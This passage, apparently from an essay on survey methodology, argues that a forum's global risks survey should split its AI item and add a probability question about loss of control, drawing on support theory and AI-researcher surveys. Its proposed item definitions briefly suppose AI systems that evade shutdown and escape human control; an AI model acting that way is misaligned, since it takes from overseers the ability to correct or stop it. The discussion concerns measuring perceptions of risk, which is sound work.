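
The second version should have the lower probability, because it covers only failure to control advanced AI, while the first covers anything caused by advances in AI, including misuse. Researchers nevertheless gave higher estimates for the second version. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming loss of control evidently brought to mind a danger that some people otherwise overlooked or discounted.

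The same study also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. IFLScience, a science news site, quotes the researchers as saying that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with 41.2% to 51.4% for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment.

Wording affects forecasts of technical progress even more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain it.

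Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, while many of their own were above 10%. Much of this gap may come from the definition, because their study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

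### The unpacking effect

Psychologists have a general explanation for why naming a danger can make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set it out in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge how likely something is from the evidence that comes to mind for it, which Tversky and Koehler call its support. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is:

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

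People asked about a broad category think of only some of what it contains. If a question lists the parts, people think of reasons they would otherwise have missed, so the parts together can receive more support than the whole. This is called the unpacking effect.

In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average estimate was 58%, but the estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the same effect even among doctors judging what was causing a patient's abdominal pain.

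Later results are less consistent. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) asked people to judge how likely a whole category was after reading some examples from it. Typical examples made little difference, and unusual ones made the category seem less likely, perhaps because people then focused on the unusual cases. The effect is more reliable when people judge each part separately than when they judge the whole category with examples listed.

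The Forum's AI item gives no examples. Adding a few might not change the ratings much, and an unusual example could even lower them. Asking about each harm separately, including loss of control, would probably reveal more worry about those harms than the single item does.

That prediction is about probabilities, which can be added across separate events. Severity ratings can't be added, so they may behave differently. Suppose a respondent would rate misuse 5, ordinary failures 4 and loss of control 7. She might rate AI as a whole 7 if she thinks of the worst case, or 5 if she averages the three ratings (rounded down from 5.33). Asking about loss of control separately would therefore produce a higher rating than asking about AI as a whole only if she averages.

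People sometimes average when they should add. In *Less Is Better*, Christopher Hsee (1998) asked people how much they would pay for a set of dinnerware. They offered about $33 for 24 intact pieces, but only about $23 for a larger set that contained the same 24 pieces, some more intact ones and nine broken ones. Mild AI harms could lower the AI item's severity score just as the broken pieces lowered the offers, but the published results don't show whether they do.

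### Dividing the AI item

The most useful change would be for the Forum to give loss of control its own item. The Forum could start from the Safety Report's three categories (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks), but couldn't copy them directly because active loss of control falls under malfunctions. The score for malfunctions would also rise if respondents worried more about chatbots inventing court cases.

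MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the finer classification of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 24 risks in seven domains. One of the risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people handing key decisions to AI and losing the ability to shape their own lives. This is close to gradual disempowerment and separate from misalignment, which covers systems that act against people's goals. But if the Forum replaced its AI item with all 24, its list would grow to 56 risks, and respondents would have to give 112 ratings. The items would also still overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a bioweapon designed with AI could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

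Three items would be enough for the Forum's purposes. They could look like this, in the style of its existing definitions:

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Harm that people cause deliberately with AI systems. Includes, but is not limited to: fraud, fabricated images and AI-assisted attacks. |
| Harm from AI under human control | Unintended harm from AI systems that people can still correct or switch off. Includes, but is not limited to: faulty advice, discriminatory decisions and job losses. |
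| Loss of human control over AI | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Includes, but is not limited to: systems that evade shutdown, and institutions that can no longer overrule systems they depend on. |

If the mean for the last item rose, readers would know that respondents had become more worried about losing control, but not whether they feared a sudden escape or a gradual transfer of power. Splitting the item again would distinguish these fears but require another two ratings.

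The boundaries would sometimes be unclear. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers belongs under the second item if its developer can stop it and under the third if not, but nobody may know which in the first days after the break-in. The draft also keeps job losses in the second item, although unemployment has its own heading elsewhere on the list. Leaving them out would make the item narrower, but respondents who associate AI mainly with redundancies might include them anyway.

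Splitting the AI item would also affect the question about 2026, where it came eighth with only about 50 votes. If those votes had been divided evenly between three items, each would have had about 17, or 1.3%, and none would have come near the top ten. Newspapers might then have reported that AI had dropped off the list. The Forum could prevent this by also publishing the combined total, which is a simple sum because each person chose only one risk. In the Executive Opinion Survey, where people choose five, the Forum would have to count the executives who picked at least one of the three.

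### Adding a probability question

The Forum stopped asking about likelihood in the 2022 edition. It wouldn't need to resume asking about every risk on the list, because readers would learn a good deal from one question about loss of control. It could ask, for example, "How likely is it that, by the end of 2036, AI systems will be operating outside anyone's control, with no realistic way of regaining it?"

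The old scale's lowest rating, "very unlikely", was too broad to separate small risks from negligible ones. A new question could instead offer under 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and over 50%, with "don't know" for people like the Nordic researchers who declined to guess.

Alternatively, the Forum could use the AI Impacts version of the question that names human inability to control AI. Readers could then compare business leaders' answers with AI researchers' answers to the same question, which no published Forum survey lets them do now. But this version covers only outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it has no ten-year deadline. Adding one would make the two groups' answers less comparable.

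The Forum could solve this more fully by copying the method of Saeri and colleagues and asking for the probability of each level of harm. With 33 risks, five levels and two periods, each person would have to give 330 numbers, which few executives would do. Defining the levels is also hard. In the summary of their scale, "severe" financial harm ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" harm starts at $100 billion, so it is unclear how to classify a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues also admit that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule could be far worse than a million deaths.

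### Publishing more of the answers

The Forum could improve its report without adding any risk items. It already publishes the share of respondents who gave the AI item each rating, so with almost no extra work it could publish the share who gave each of the 33 risks a 7. Readers could then see whether AI divides opinion more than, say, inflation does, though they still wouldn't learn why respondents chose a 7.

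Written answers could show which AI risks respondents have in mind. If the Forum brought back its follow-up question for people who rate a risk 7, about 300 people might answer it for AI. Two readers could independently sort the answers into categories such as misinformation, job losses and loss of control, then compare their decisions. At a minute per answer, the sorting would take each reader about five hours. The Forum could publish the counts without quoting anyone, which would protect respondents' anonymity.

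Such counts would probably understate concern about control, because people write down what comes to mind first. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The article notes that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about other problems day to day. The 3% would be a reasonable minimum for the share who had the subject in mind, but a poor estimate of how many would call it serious if asked.

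### Are the changes worth the cost?

A new list would break the series, because no formula would convert the three new scores into the old one. Readers couldn't tell whether concern about AI as a whole had risen since the last edition. But the series is only three editions old, and the Forum has revised both its list and its rating method several times before.

The Forum could also keep the old item for one more year by giving it to a random half of respondents and the three new items to the other half. This split would connect the old series to the new one. It would also test whether people who rate the harms separately score any of them higher than others score AI as a whole. With about 550 people in each half, the margin of error for a mean would be around 0.13 points instead of 0.1, if the sample were random.

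The added length is a smaller problem. Replacing one item with three would raise the number of ratings from 66 to 70. People abandon long questionnaires, and the Forum already loses about a third of its respondents between the severity ratings and the questions about policies. If four more ratings were too many, the Forum could show each person a random selection of risks, as it does for the map of connections.

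A more serious objection is that business leaders may not know enough about AI to give meaningful answers. Few could judge whether a future system might evade shutdown, and their estimates would partly reflect recent news. This is a good reason not to treat the answers as forecasts, but the question would still belong in a survey of perceptions, where the Forum already asks the same people about the collapse of ice sheets and the release of biological weapons. YouGov has also asked ordinary American adults about control of AI in plain language.

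Others may worry that the question would suggest a risk respondents hadn't considered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for how it frames its question about extinction, and the different answers to different versions of that question show that framing matters. The Forum's current AI item isn't neutral either, because respondents must supply their own examples of "adverse outcomes" and will probably think first of the harms that newspapers cover most. If the Forum gave half its respondents the current item and half the direct question, it could at least measure how much the wording changes their answers.
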